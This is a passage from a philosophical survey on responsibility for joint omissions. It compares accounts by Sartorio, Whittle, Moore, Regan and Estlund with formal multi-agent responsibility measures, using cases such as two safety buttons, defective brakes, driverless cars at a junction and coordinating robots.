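Another response is to keep the principle that responsibility for an outcome requires causing it. Whittle does this in *Responsibility in Context* (2017), and also agrees with Sartorio that Alice is responsible for the explosion in Two Buttons but not in One Stuck. Whittle therefore has to reject step 3 and say that Alice's failure is a cause only in Two Buttons.

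Whittle is a *contextualist* about causation, which means holding that whether a causal claim is true depends partly on the context. Suppose a patient needs at least 100 mg of a drug to survive and receives exactly that. The dose caused the survival if we compare it with no drug, as we would in a war zone without supplies, but not if we compare it with 200 mg, as we would in a rich hospital that normally gives that much.

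By the same reasoning, a causal model should have variables only for what Whittle calls serious possibilities. Bob's pressing the button is one, since it was his job and he could have changed his mind at the last moment. We may therefore suppose that he pressed it, as the 2005 definition allows, and then the explosion depends on what Alice does. A jammed button, by contrast, normally stays jammed until somebody repairs it, so we treat the jam as part of the background. What Alice does then makes no difference.

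This also replaces Sartorio's contrast between human and mechanical failure, which Whittle finds unexplained and probably mistaken. In her counterexample, John ignores a drowning child while an old, lazy shark that has just eaten a big dinner is nearby. The shark might have attacked John, but he would probably have been fine. The possible obstacle is not a person, yet it hardly excuses him. Whittle concludes that what matters is how likely the obstacle was to prevent the rescue.

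Sartorio could reply that there was probably no obstacle here, whereas button B was stuck. Another of Whittle's cases, adapted from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, is harder for her. The obstacle in this case is a person, a villain called Emery who is certain to release sharks if anyone tries to save the child. John doesn't know this and stays on the beach. Whittle finds it counterintuitive to hold John responsible for the death in this case but not when the sharks are already in the water. Fischer and Ravizza disagree and do hold him responsible. Whittle says contextualism predicts such disagreement, since more than one model may fit the case, and she counts this in its favour.

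The view is harder to accept when we vary the workers. Suppose Bob is so lazy that there is no chance he will press the button. His pressing it is then not a serious possibility in the statistical sense, but Whittle argues that it still belongs in the model because it was his duty. So Alice's failure is still a cause. But if Alice *knows* that he won't press it, Whittle says her failure is not a cause, because she may take his inaction as given. Sartorio had argued in 2004 that what people know is irrelevant to what their omissions cause. She also thought that even if the other worker was completely determined to do the wrong thing, this would not excuse the first worker.

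The drawback of rejecting step 3 is that what Alice caused then depends on Bob's duties and on what she knew about him, as well as on what happened to the buttons. We may also be choosing the model to fit the verdict we already want. Whittle answers that we can defend a model by pointing to probabilities, abilities and norms without assuming that anybody is responsible for the outcome. She accepts that sometimes no model will be best, in which case there is no fact about whether the person is responsible for the outcome. We should then judge only the omission itself, as we would if we didn't know what it had caused.

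### Moore: neither omitter is responsible

The legal philosopher Michael Moore rejects step 1. In *Four Friendly Critics* (Moore, 2012), a reply to Sartorio and three others, he maintains that absences can't be causes. He also holds that when each of two omissions would have been enough for the harm, so that neither was necessary, neither omitter is morally responsible for it. On this view, Alice and Bob are not responsible for the explosion, so we need neither disjunctive causes nor contextualism.

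As Sartorio warned, nobody is then responsible for the explosion, even though the two workers could together have prevented it and had no excuse for not doing so. This is a *responsibility gap*. It arises only because both workers did wrong, since if Bob had pressed his button, Alice alone would have been responsible for the explosion.

Moore's position may be less lenient than it sounds. He treats culpability as a component of blameworthiness separate from wrongdoing, so he can still say that Alice and Bob are culpable for reading magazines in an emergency. But they would be just as culpable if a third worker had sealed the room, so this will not satisfy anyone who thinks they must also answer for the explosion. Moore describes this part of the exchange as trading intuitions about related cases, and it is hard to see what else could decide the matter.

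We could also treat Two Buttons and One Stuck alike by holding Alice responsible for the explosion in both, which would leave step 1 intact. According to Sartorio, Derek Parfit seems to have believed that whether the other factor is a person or a natural mechanism can't make a moral difference of this kind. But people would then be responsible for outcomes that a purely natural obstacle kept them from preventing, such as the death of a child surrounded by sharks.

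### The car with defective brakes

Lawyers have their own version of Two Buttons. A company rents out a car without discovering that the brakes are defective. The driver never tries to brake, and the car hits a pedestrian. The car would have stopped if and only if the company had repaired the brakes and the driver had used them.

Legal scholars trace the example to *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a decision of the Alabama Supreme Court, but the facts of the actual case were disputed. The car hit Adams, who sued the rental company. Justice Sayre wrote that the evidence on whether the brakes were defective was in "irreconcilable conflict". Some of it suggested that the driver, Bertie Green, had sped across a crowded crossing without trying to brake, and that this, rather than any defect, had caused the injury. The court reversed the judgment for Adams because the trial judge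 had refused to give the jury two instructions that the company was entitled to if the jury accepted this account.

Wright (2025), in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, admits that he and others had long misdescribed the decision. They usually said that the brakes were defective and that the court excused the company because the accident would have happened anyway. Wright now says that the court found insufficient evidence of a defect. That is closer to the opinion, although the court reversed because of the refused instructions. The case is therefore not a precedent for excusing one party's omission because of another's.

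Wright compares it with a recent Florida case in which a jury held both Tesla and a driver liable for a fatal crash. The driver was speeding and had bent down to pick up his phone, and the car's design let him override the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. In Wright's view, the driver's inattention and the design were both but-for causes, because either an attentive driver or brakes that he could not override would have prevented the crash. This assumes that an attentive driver would have had time to stop. The case is like the one in which either Lucy or Linus could have held the ball, and is not a double omission.

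In a true double omission, where the brakes really were defective, Wright thinks that priority goes to the omission that first makes the braking process fail irretrievably, because nobody can cause the failure of a process that has already failed. On his view, the defect came first, so it was a cause of the injury, and the driver's failure to brake was not. Fischer reports that Wright earlier gave priority to the driver's omission and switched to the rental company's in 2022. Moore and many other legal theorists find the idea of such priority unintelligible. Fischer also mentions two legal scholars, David A. Fischer and Jane Stapleton, who would settle these cases by norms or policy instead of a test for factual causes.

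If Wright is right, timing can settle which omission was the cause in some cases where both partners omit. Suppose Lucy leaves for summer camp in the morning and Charlie Brown decides only at noon to stay in bed. Her absence had already ruined the kick, so she alone caused the failure. But the rule doesn't help with Alice and Bob, who both had to press at the same moment. It also implies that a driver who never tried to stop didn't cause the injury, because the car had a defect he didn't know about.

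The brakes also complicate Sartorio's contrast between human and mechanical failure, because a defective brake is a mechanical failure that may result from a human one. Sayre held that a company renting out cars for use on public roads has a duty to inspect them, which it owes to other people on the road as well as to the driver. If the company skipped the inspection, the injury depended entirely on people's wrongdoing, and by Sartorio's reasoning the driver shares responsibility for it. If the company did inspect the car and the brakes failed through nobody's fault, the driver is merely lucky. Likewise, Alice's responsibility when button B gets stuck would depend on whether a mechanic had skipped its last service.

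## How the verdict changes with the counterfactual test

Whether the chemical would have exploded if Alice had pressed her button depends on what we assume Bob would have done. The but-for test holds his conduct fixed, so if neither worker pressed, neither omission was a cause. Computer scientists who study groups of people and artificial agents have tried other assumptions about the partner. For the same two workers, their verdicts range from neither being responsible to both being responsible.

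We compare the case in which neither worker presses with one in which Bob presses and only Alice omits to.

### The others do what they did

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) apply the but-for test to agents in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*. They call an agent *passively responsible* for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent could have prevented it with everyone else's actions unchanged.

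So nobody is passively responsible if neither worker pressed. If Bob pressed but Alice didn't, she is passively responsible because she could have sealed the room by pressing. Bob isn't, since his only alternative was not to press.

Parker and colleagues also call an agent *actively* responsible for an outcome if its conduct guarantees that outcome whatever the others do, provided that the outcome was not already inevitable. Leaving one button unpressed guarantees the explosion, so if neither worker presses, both are actively responsible without being passively responsible. It is odd to call them actively responsible when neither of them did anything.

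Passive responsibility is more useful before the event than after it. Suppose Alice wants to be sure of avoiding passive responsibility for an explosion. If she doesn't press her button, Bob may press his, and then she will be passively responsible. If she presses, she can't be. If Bob reasons the same way, both press. Parker and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every agent chooses a plan that cannot make it passively responsible for missing a shared goal, the group reaches the goal, even without communicating, unless the goal was impossible from the start. But such a plan doesn't always exist. If two people must wear the same colour without discussing it beforehand, any colour may be the wrong one.

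### The others might do anything

A more demanding test comes from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated and criticised this principle in 1969. In several recent papers on artificial agents, "could have done otherwise" means that the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. Their term is counterfactual responsibility, but since all the tests here are counterfactual, we call it *strategic responsibility*.

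If Alice presses, the chemical may still explode, because Bob may not press. Neither of them ever has a strategy that guarantees safety, so nobody is strategically responsible if both omit to press. The same is true if only Alice omits to press. Hers is then the only contribution missing, but she still could not have guaranteed safety, because Bob could have gone on reading instead of pressing.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, describe a real procedure with the same structure. To launch a Minuteman II missile, the US President has to order it, and then two officers have to turn keys twelve feet apart at the same time. If the missile launches, all three are responsible, since each could have stopped it. If the President gives the order and one officer doesn't turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because neither officer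 could have guaranteed that the other would turn the key. This is a responsibility gap, like the one Moore's view leaves in the chemical plant case.

The same asymmetry arises whenever success needs every partner, because each can guarantee failure but none can guarantee success. If they all choose at once, everyone is strategically responsible for a joint success and nobody for a joint failure. That may suit missiles, where people fear the launch, but it is a poor fit for joint actions that were supposed to succeed.

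Having the partners act one after another sometimes helps. Jiang and Naumov (2025) explain in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that in many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. The board decides first. If it supports the petition, the governor can save the prisoner for certain, and is responsible for the execution if he refuses. If the board refuses, nobody is responsible, because the board could not have guaranteed that the governor would agree, and the governor could no longer save the prisoner. If the governor went first instead, nobody would be responsible when he refused.

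Lucy's usual trick resembles the governor's refusal. Charlie Brown is already in the air when she moves the ball, so she could guarantee the kick by keeping still, assuming he wouldn't miss. She alone is strategically responsible. If he stays in bed instead, nobody is strategically responsible. He could not have guaranteed the kick by getting up, because Lucy could have moved the ball, as she usually does, and she could not have guaranteed it once he had decided to stay in bed. The test seems fair to him here, because it doesn't hold him responsible for something he could never have guaranteed.

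### Responsibility for the gap

When nobody is responsible for an outcome, we can still ask who is responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call an agent *second-order responsible* if the outcome lies in the gap and the agent could have guaranteed that it would not. The clemency board is second-order responsible because, if it had supported the petition, either the prisoner would have lived or the governor would have been responsible for the execution. Similarly, suppose nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. A reviewer who was assigned the paper and ignored it is responsible, but if the chair never assigned it to anyone, the chair is second-order responsible.

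Responsibility can also be defined at third and higher orders. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at some order up to n, provided that the group could have avoided the harm. Qi Shi, who introduced these higher orders in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), uses them to diagnose problems in organisations. An ordinary gap often means that managers did not assign tasks in an accountable way, while a second-order gap often means that the leadership did not properly define the managers' roles.

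None of this helps with Alice and Bob, who choose simultaneously. Every combination of choices that leads to an explosion lies in the gap. To guarantee that there is no gap, Alice would have to guarantee that there is no explosion, which she can't do.

### Which procedures avoid gaps

Naumov and Tao's main theorem concerns procedures with two possible outcomes in which everyone knows what has happened so far. Such a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that however events unfold, at some point one agent could guarantee either outcome. In one of their examples, a dean may settle a question alone or hand it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. No committee member can ever guarantee a result, so none is ever responsible. The dean is always responsible, even for the committee's decision, because the dean could have decided the other way at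 the start.

The theorem is less bleak than it sounds, because it requires somebody to be responsible whether the outcome is good or bad. Jiang and Naumov look for gaps only when the outcome is bad, and a procedure can avoid those gaps without a dictator. Suppose two factories on a river each have 10 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg kills the fish. Either factory can save the fish by not releasing its waste, so if the fish die, both are responsible, although neither could have killed them alone. By the same reasoning, a failure leaves no gap if any one partner could have ensured success alone, though a task like that hardly needs joint action.

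Naumov and Tao also point out limits to the theorem. With three possible outcomes, an agent may be able to prevent each of them without being able to guarantee any, in which case there is neither a gap nor a dictator. Agents may also lack information. Someone who draws the short straw could have drawn the long one, but didn't know which it was. They therefore require, roughly, that a responsible agent knew how to prevent the outcome. Under that definition, the procedures without gaps include every elected dictatorship whose dictator knows how to secure either outcome, and some others.

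Having too many responsible agents can also be a problem, because each can blame the others. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study procedures in which agents act in turn and see all earlier moves. If such a procedure never makes two agents responsible for the same outcome, it must be an elected dictatorship, in which the agents choose one of them to decide alone. With only two agents, one of them must be able to guarantee either outcome from the start.

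Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, want several agents to be responsible so that they can check each other. They keep the decisions as they are and change who makes them. In their example there are three lakes and three factories, each on the shore of two lakes. The factories take turns dumping their waste, and the fish in a lake die if two factories dump there. When each factory decides for itself, the fish can die in some ways that leave nobody responsible. If one company runs the second and third factories, it can always save all the fish, so someone is responsible whenever fish die. Merging the first and second factories instead still leaves some cases where nobody is responsible. Mohsen and Naumov give a fast algorithm that finds a division of control with at least k responsible agents for every harm, if one exists, and prove that k agents are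 then enough.

For Alice and Bob, the equivalent remedy is to give one worker both buttons. That worker could guarantee safety and would be responsible for any explosion. The officers at a missile site sit too far apart for one of them to turn both keys. This makes an unauthorised launch harder but leaves the gap in responsibility open.

### Needed in a set that was enough

Suppose three men push a car off a cliff, and two would have been enough. No one man's pushing guaranteed the fall, so nobody is actively responsible. If any one of them had stopped, the car would still have fallen, so nobody is passively or strategically responsible either. Parker and colleagues find it intuitive that each man is at least somewhat responsible, and they adapt another notion of responsibility from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees.

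An agent is *contributively responsible* for an outcome if it belongs to some set of agents that meets two conditions:

- What the members of the set actually did guaranteed the outcome, whatever everyone else did.
- Without this agent, what the remaining members did would not have guaranteed it.

Any two of the pushers form such a set, so all three men are contributively responsible.

In the two-button case, Alice forms such a set by herself. Her not pressing guarantees the explosion, and both workers might press if we hold nobody's conduct fixed. She is therefore contributively responsible whether or not Bob presses. Bob is also responsible if he doesn't press, but not if he does, because his pressing never helps to guarantee an explosion.

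Parker and colleagues prove that unless an outcome was inevitable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. The conduct of the whole group guaranteed the outcome. If we then stop holding the members' actions fixed, one member at a time, the guarantee is gone by the time every member could have done anything. It must therefore have disappeared when we freed some particular member, and that member is contributively responsible.

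The test also reproduces Sartorio's two verdicts, that Alice is responsible when Bob ignores his button but not when his button is jammed. If we treat the jam as part of the initial circumstances, the explosion was inevitable, so nobody is responsible for it. This supports Sartorio less than it seems to, because we simply chose to vary what people do and not what machinery does.

The main drawback of contributive responsibility is that it is too easy to establish. When a candidate wins by eleven votes to none, all eleven voters are contributively responsible, just as the six winning voters are after a 6–5 win. An agent can also be responsible for a result it had little reason to expect. Parker and colleagues would like to require that the outcome was reasonably likely from the agent's point of view, but their model contains no probabilities.

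Mohsen and Naumov also mention *best-effort* responsibility, which gives similar verdicts. If three people vote by secret ballot to kill a cat, each is responsible because each did not cast a vote that could only have helped the cat. Pressing a button could likewise only have helped, so Alice and Bob are both responsible if neither presses. This is simpler than looking for sets, but it makes sense only when all agents act once and at the same time.

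### The others do their best

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among the responsible agents, as Friedenberg and Halpern do for blame. The calculation starts with all the agents doing their best to prevent the outcome. They then switch, one at a time, to what they actually did, and the calculation records how much each switch raises the probability of the outcome. An agent's share is the average increase from its switch over all possible orders.

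Mu and Najib's example is a junction in the snow. Two driverless cars approach it from different directions, neither brakes, and they crash. If car 1 had braked, it would have had a 0.8 chance of stopping. Car 2 would have had only a 0.4 chance. One car's stopping is enough to avoid a crash, so the probabilities are:

| Which cars don't brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither (both brake) | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
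| only car 1 | 0.6 |
| only car 2 | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

There are two possible orders. If car 1 switches to not braking first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6. If it switches second, it raises it from 0.2 to 1. For car 2, the probability goes from 0.12 to 0.2 or from 0.6 to 1. The shares are therefore:

- car 1: ½ × 0.48 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.64
- car 2: ½ × 0.08 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.24

The two shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk of a crash even if both cars had braked, and Mu and Najib assign it to nobody. If both cars brake and slide into each other anyway, both shares are zero.

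Car 1 bears a larger share because it gave up the better chance of preventing the crash. Whatever car 2 does, braking by car 1 removes four fifths of the remaining risk, while braking by car 2 removes only two fifths. If braking by car 2 were certain to work, the shares would be 0.4 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2.

This seems right as long as the difference in ability is a matter of luck. But if car 2 stops badly because its owner has driven on worn tyres for years, that neglect reduces car 2's share even though it made a crash more likely. To avoid this, we would have to count replacing the tyres as one of the things the owner could have done.

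For the two buttons, we start with both workers pressing and no explosion, then switch each worker in turn to what they actually did. If neither pressed, the first switch raises the probability of an explosion from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each worker goes first in one of the two orders, so each has a share of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If only Alice failed to press, Bob's switch adds nothing, because he did press, which was the best he could do. Alice's switch adds 1 in either order, so her share is 1.

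### The four tests side by side

| Test | What we assume about the others | Neither presses | Only Alice omits to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | They do what they did | nobody | Alice |
| **Strategic** | They might do anything | nobody | nobody |
| **Contributive** | Those in a chosen set do what they did; the rest might do anything | both | Alice |
| **Shapley shares** | Those who have not yet switched do their best | ½ each | Alice 1, Bob 0 |

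Alice does the same thing in both cases. Bob's laziness clears her completely under the passive test and halves her responsibility under the Shapley shares. Anyone who thinks a partner's wrongdoing shouldn't improve one's own position will prefer the contributive test, which gives the same verdict on Alice in both cases. The strategic test also gives the same verdict in both, but only because it clears her each time. Shares are still hard to avoid if there is a fixed sum to divide, such as a repair bill.

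All four tests give the wrong verdict when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and only Suzy's rock hits it. The bottle stays whole only if both children refrain, just as the room is sealed only if both workers press, so the verdicts are the same as when neither worker presses. Depending on the test, nobody is responsible, both children are, or each is half responsible. Unlike Halpern's definition, the tests ignore what happens between the throws and the outcome.

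### What a group could have done together

The verdicts of the passive and strategic tests depend on what one agent could have done. Friedenberg and Halpern think this misses something when the agents could have coordinated. In their example, a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each is almost sure that ten others will, so they all overfish and the fish die out. Each fisherman is right that his own restraint would have made no difference, so his individual blameworthiness is close to 0, although the group is clearly to blame.

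Friedenberg and Halpern assess the group by comparing what it did with what it could have arranged:

group blameworthiness = (fall in the probability of the harm) × (N − extra cost) / N

The fall in probability is how much less likely the group could have made the outcome by coordinating, the extra cost is what coordinating would have cost its members, and N determines how much costs matter. If the group had several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest value. Fishermen's blameworthiness for overfishing is low if they share no language, because they could hardly have coordinated, and high if they could easily have agreed on fines.

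The Shapley value then divides the result among the members. If we ignore costs and uncertainty, the shares are the same as Mu and Najib's. At the junction, car 1 alone could have lowered the probability of a crash by 0.8, car 2 alone by 0.4 and the two together by 0.88. Averaging each car's contribution over the two orders again gives 0.64 for car 1 and 0.24 for car 2. Friedenberg and Halpern start from what the agents did and measure how much they could have improved on it, while Mu and Najib start from the best conduct and work towards what the agents did, but both methods average the same differences.

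The verdict also depends on costs and beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everybody thinks it should pass, but five members vote no. One of the five believed that each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, that members could raise these chances by pressuring each other, and that changing her own vote would have a high cost. Relative to her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost a quarter as much, hers would be 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have helped pressure the others.

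The formula's implications for Alice and Bob are less clear. They had no time to contact each other, so one could argue that the cost of coordinating was prohibitive and that the pair is hardly to blame, like the fishermen without a common language. But both already knew what they were supposed to do. If we take the plant's safety instructions to have coordinated them in advance, the extra cost is close to zero, the pair's blameworthiness is close to 1, and each worker gets about half of it. Anyone applying the formula has to choose between these descriptions first.

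The philosopher David Cooper thought that a group's blame may be impossible to divide among its members. In 1968 he compared a group to a stew, whose flavour depends on how the ingredients combine, so that we can't credit a share of it to the carrots. Friedenberg and Halpern note that he would probably reject their requirement that the members' shares add up to the group's blame. If Cooper is right about Alice and Bob, they may together be fully to blame for the explosion without each being to blame for half of it.

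## When each omits because the other will

Suppose Charlie Brown stays in bed because he is sure that Lucy won't bring the ball, and Lucy leaves it in the cupboard because she is sure that he will stay in bed. Both are right. Alice and Bob, the two workers at the chemical plant, could say in their defence only that pressing one button would have been useless, whereas for Charlie Brown or Lucy, turning up alone would have been worse than staying at home, since it would have meant an afternoon on an empty field.

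### Whiff and Poof

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, puts numbers on this situation. Two agents called Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence whether the other pushes. The numbers give the value of the resulting state of the world:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. If either had pushed alone, the value would have been 0 instead of 6. Each did the best he could given what the other did, yet together they got 6 when they could have had 10 by both pushing.

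Regan criticizes act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right exactly when no other act open to the agent would have had better consequences in the circumstances. The circumstances include what other people do, so Whiff and Poof both act rightly if neither pushes. They also both act rightly if both push, so the view allows the best result but does not guarantee it.

Regan agrees that Whiff and Poof should both push, but denies that this follows from act-utilitarianism. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, the theory implies that Whiff shouldn't push either, however reasonable it was to expect better of Poof. Arguing that the two must have the same duty because they are in the same position doesn't help either. Regan changes the numbers so that the value is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. If the two had to act alike, they would both push and get 3, although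 they could have had 4.

We could instead tell each agent to do his part in the pattern that would be best if everyone followed it. But then Whiff would have to push even when Poof doesn't, with a result of 0. Regan wants a theory to be *adaptable*: the people who satisfy it, however many there are, must together produce the best result possible given what everyone else does. He proves that no theory can be adaptable if it only tells agents which act to perform. Whiff and Poof show why:

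1. Suppose Poof doesn't push. If the theory allowed Whiff to push, he could satisfy it and get 0 when he could have had 6. So an adaptable theory must tell him not to push.
2. By the same reasoning, if Whiff doesn't push, the theory must tell Poof not to push.
3. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory and get 6. An adaptable theory would have guaranteed them 10.

If we want to find fault with either of them, we therefore have to look at more than whether he pushed.

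### Slice and Patch

A medical example in Estlund (2020), *Precis of Utopophobia*, makes it harder to accept that nobody is at fault. A patient will die, though not painfully, unless Slice operates and Patch stitches up the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Slice and Patch are each going golfing whether or not the other attends to the patient. Slice surely shouldn't cut, because nobody will stitch, and Patch can't be required to stitch a wound that isn't there. Estlund points out that three plausible claims cannot all be true:

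- It is morally wrong if the patient is left to die.
- If something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently.
- Neither Slice nor Patch had an obligation to act differently.

Strictly speaking, Patch does not omit to stitch, because he couldn't have stitched without an incision. He omits to stay at the hospital and be available. Slice could have cut. He has an excellent reason not to, but that isn't why he doesn't, since he would have gone golfing anyway. Charlie Brown and Lucy, unlike the surgeons, each stay away because the other will.

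Estlund also discusses a similar problem for a single person, Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. He won't write it, so arguably he ought not to accept. We can still say that he violates a requirement to do both, but no one person decides whether Slice cuts *and* Patch stitches.

### A requirement on nobody in particular

Estlund gives up the second claim and allows moral wrongs that no agent commits. He proposes a *Plural Requirement* that Slice cuts and Patch stitches, which means that:

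1. if Slice cuts, Patch is obligated to stitch;
2. if Patch stitches, Slice is obligated to cut;
3. it ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches.

Without the third condition, the two could meet the requirement by going golfing. Estlund does not define the "ought" in that condition here, but says it is not an obligation on any agent.

This explains why the doctors seem to wrong the patient, but it leaves nobody to hold responsible. Going further than Estlund and assigning the duty to the pair itself would still leave open what each doctor has to answer for, and two people on a golf course are not obviously an agent that can have duties. The first condition also has the odd consequence that Slice could oblige Patch to stitch by making the incision, though this would put the patient's last hours at risk because Patch might not do it.

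### Being ready to cooperate

Regan looks for the fault in the agents' attitudes and beliefs. On his theory, *co-operative utilitarianism*, each agent should do five things:

1. be willing to take part in a joint attempt to produce the best consequences;
2. identify the others who are willing and able to take part;
3. find out how everyone else is behaving or would respond;
4. work out the best plan for the willing group, given that behaviour;
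5. do his or her own part in the plan.

Slice and Patch both fail at the first step. If a surgeon was willing to operate but correctly found that nobody would stitch, leaving the patient alone would satisfy the theory. Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang on a similar case, in which launching a lifeboat takes two people and only one volunteers. The volunteer can only offer and stand ready.

The second step causes difficulties. Suppose Whiff and Poof are both willing to cooperate, but each takes the other to be selfish, so neither pushes. If both counted as satisfying the theory, it would not be adaptable, because they would get 6 instead of 10. Regan therefore requires them to identify each other correctly. But whether Poof is available to cooperate depends partly on whether he recognises that Whiff is, and vice versa, so the theory may be circular. Regan spends a chapter and an appendix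 on a procedure meant to avoid this, in which agents check each other for mistakes and exclude anyone who has made one. Even if the procedure works, people can fail to satisfy the theory because of an honest mistake about their partners. That may be acceptable in an account of what people should do, but such a failure is not enough to show that they are to blame.

Pinkert's *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (2015) also adds a requirement to act consequentialism. Agents must do what is best in the actual situation, and it must also be true that they would have done what is best in certain situations that did not arise. Pinkert interprets this as a requirement of moral virtue, which involves acting rightly reliably and for the right reasons. If those situations include one in which Patch stays to stitch, Slice fails the requirement, because Slice would still have gone golfing.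 Patch fails it for the corresponding reason. We can then find fault with both without saying that Slice should have cut a patient whom nobody would stitch.

But conditional willingness does not guarantee success. Suppose Whiff would push if Poof did, and Poof would push if Whiff did. Both conditionals can be true while neither pushes, because each will push only if the other does. If we ask only how each would respond to the other's pushing, both pass the test and still get 6.

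People may often be in this position without knowing it. Frankfurt School's *Homo cooperans* (2026), a university article on a global study by Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk, reports that people systematically underestimate how willing others are to cooperate. If so, some people who stay at home because they expect their partner to do the same are mistaken.

### Three surgeons who do not cut

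Imagine three hospitals, each with a patient like Estlund's. The surgeons are Ames, Bell and Cole, and none of them makes an incision.

| | What she knows about the person who should stitch | What she would have done with a partner she knew to be willing |
|---|---|---|
| **Ames** | He has gone golfing | Cut |
| **Bell** | He has gone golfing | Gone golfing anyway |
| **Cole** | Nothing; in fact he is waiting to be called | Cut |

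Ames is not to blame, at least if she couldn't have found another partner. Bell was right not to cut, but she would have let the patient die even if her partner had stayed. Cole was willing to operate, and whether we should criticise her depends on whether she could have found out that her partner was willing too.

An observer who knows only that there was no incision cannot tell the three apart. Regan makes the same point about a case in which Poof doesn't push because he is selfish, and Whiff, who is well-meaning, doesn't push because he knows Poof won't. They do the same thing, but Regan holds Poof entirely responsible for the lack of cooperation. Success can be just as misleading, since they get 10 without cooperating if both are selfish and wrongly believe that pushing serves their own interests.

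To distinguish Ames from Bell, we would need other evidence, such as whether she phoned her partner or looked for a replacement. Her record with willing partners would also help, but she may have behaved differently this time. As with the agent who could not lay cables because nobody had dug a trench, the difficulty is that we want to know what someone would have done in a situation that did not arise.

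Bell might say she couldn't bring herself to work on a sunny Saturday. Estlund argues that this is no excuse. In his example, Bill is so selfish that he can't bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish. He is still able to take it to the curb, so he is still required to. It would make no difference if everyone else were equally selfish. By the same reasoning, Bell's unwillingness doesn't make her unable to operate.

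### Knowing enough to succeed together

Cole and her partner could have saved the patient, but each needed to know something about the other. *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* (Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance 2007) defines a team as *jointly able* to achieve a goal if its members know enough to achieve it, should they choose to, despite gaps or mistakes in their beliefs. Even when a plan would work, a team may not be jointly able, because there may be several such plans and the partners may fail if each follows a different one.

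To test for joint ability, we start with all the strategies that each agent could follow and eliminate the inferior ones. An agent drops a strategy s if she has another, t, such that:

- she believes that t succeeds whenever s does, given the strategies that she thinks the others have kept;
- she does not believe the converse.

We repeat this until nobody drops any more strategies. The team is jointly able to achieve the goal exactly when *every* combination of the remaining strategies achieves it.

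In the paper's examples, one agent acts first and the other responds. We can illustrate two of them with a flag. Charlie Brown has to decide whether to go to the field without knowing whether it will rain. Linus knows, and Charlie Brown can see whether Linus has raised a flag, but they have never agreed on what the flag means.

Suppose Linus and Charlie Brown's goal is that in dry weather the flag is up and Charlie Brown goes out, and in wet weather the flag is down and he stays at home. They can achieve this because Linus has only one way of doing his part and Charlie Brown knows that Linus knows the weather, so Charlie Brown can tell from the flag what to do.

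Suppose the flag's position no longer matters, and the goal is only that Charlie Brown goes out if it is dry and stays at home if it is wet. This goal is easier to satisfy, but they are no longer jointly able to achieve it. Linus might raise the flag for dry weather or for rain. Either code would work if both used it, but Charlie Brown cannot know which one Linus has chosen. A team can therefore lose the ability to achieve a goal when the goal is made less demanding.

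Liu, Liang and Liu (2023), in *Epistemic JAADL*, develop a related logic in which agents can act at the same time. In their example, two equally strong robots can each push a carriage or wait. The carriage stays where it is if both push or both wait, and moves if only one pushes. If the robots need it to stay put for one more step, either combination works. But neither robot can rule out pushing or waiting, so they might choose differently and move the carriage. It would then be hard to say which robot made the mistake.

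False beliefs can also leave partners unable to do something they could otherwise do together. When the carriage is in another position, the first robot has to push and the second has to wait. If both know where the carriage is, elimination leaves only this combination. But Liu and colleagues consider a version in which the first robot mistakes the position for one where it should wait. It then rules out pushing, and the carriage never reaches the goal.

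Whiff and Poof pass this test if their goal is the outcome worth 10 and both know the numbers. Not pushing can never achieve that outcome, whereas pushing achieves it if the other robot pushes too. Each therefore rules out not pushing, which leaves only the combination in which both push, so they are jointly able to get 10. They may still get 6, because Ghaderi and colleagues' definition covers what a team could do if its members chose to pursue the goal, not whether they will pursue it. Whiff knows which combination is best but may not know whether Poof is aiming for it, so the robots can share a goal and still not know which combination to use.

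The robots had two plans and no way to choose between them, so a robot that pushed while the other waited did not neglect an obvious part in a joint plan. If they could have communicated beforehand, their omission was failing to settle on one plan.

### The duty to tell one's partner

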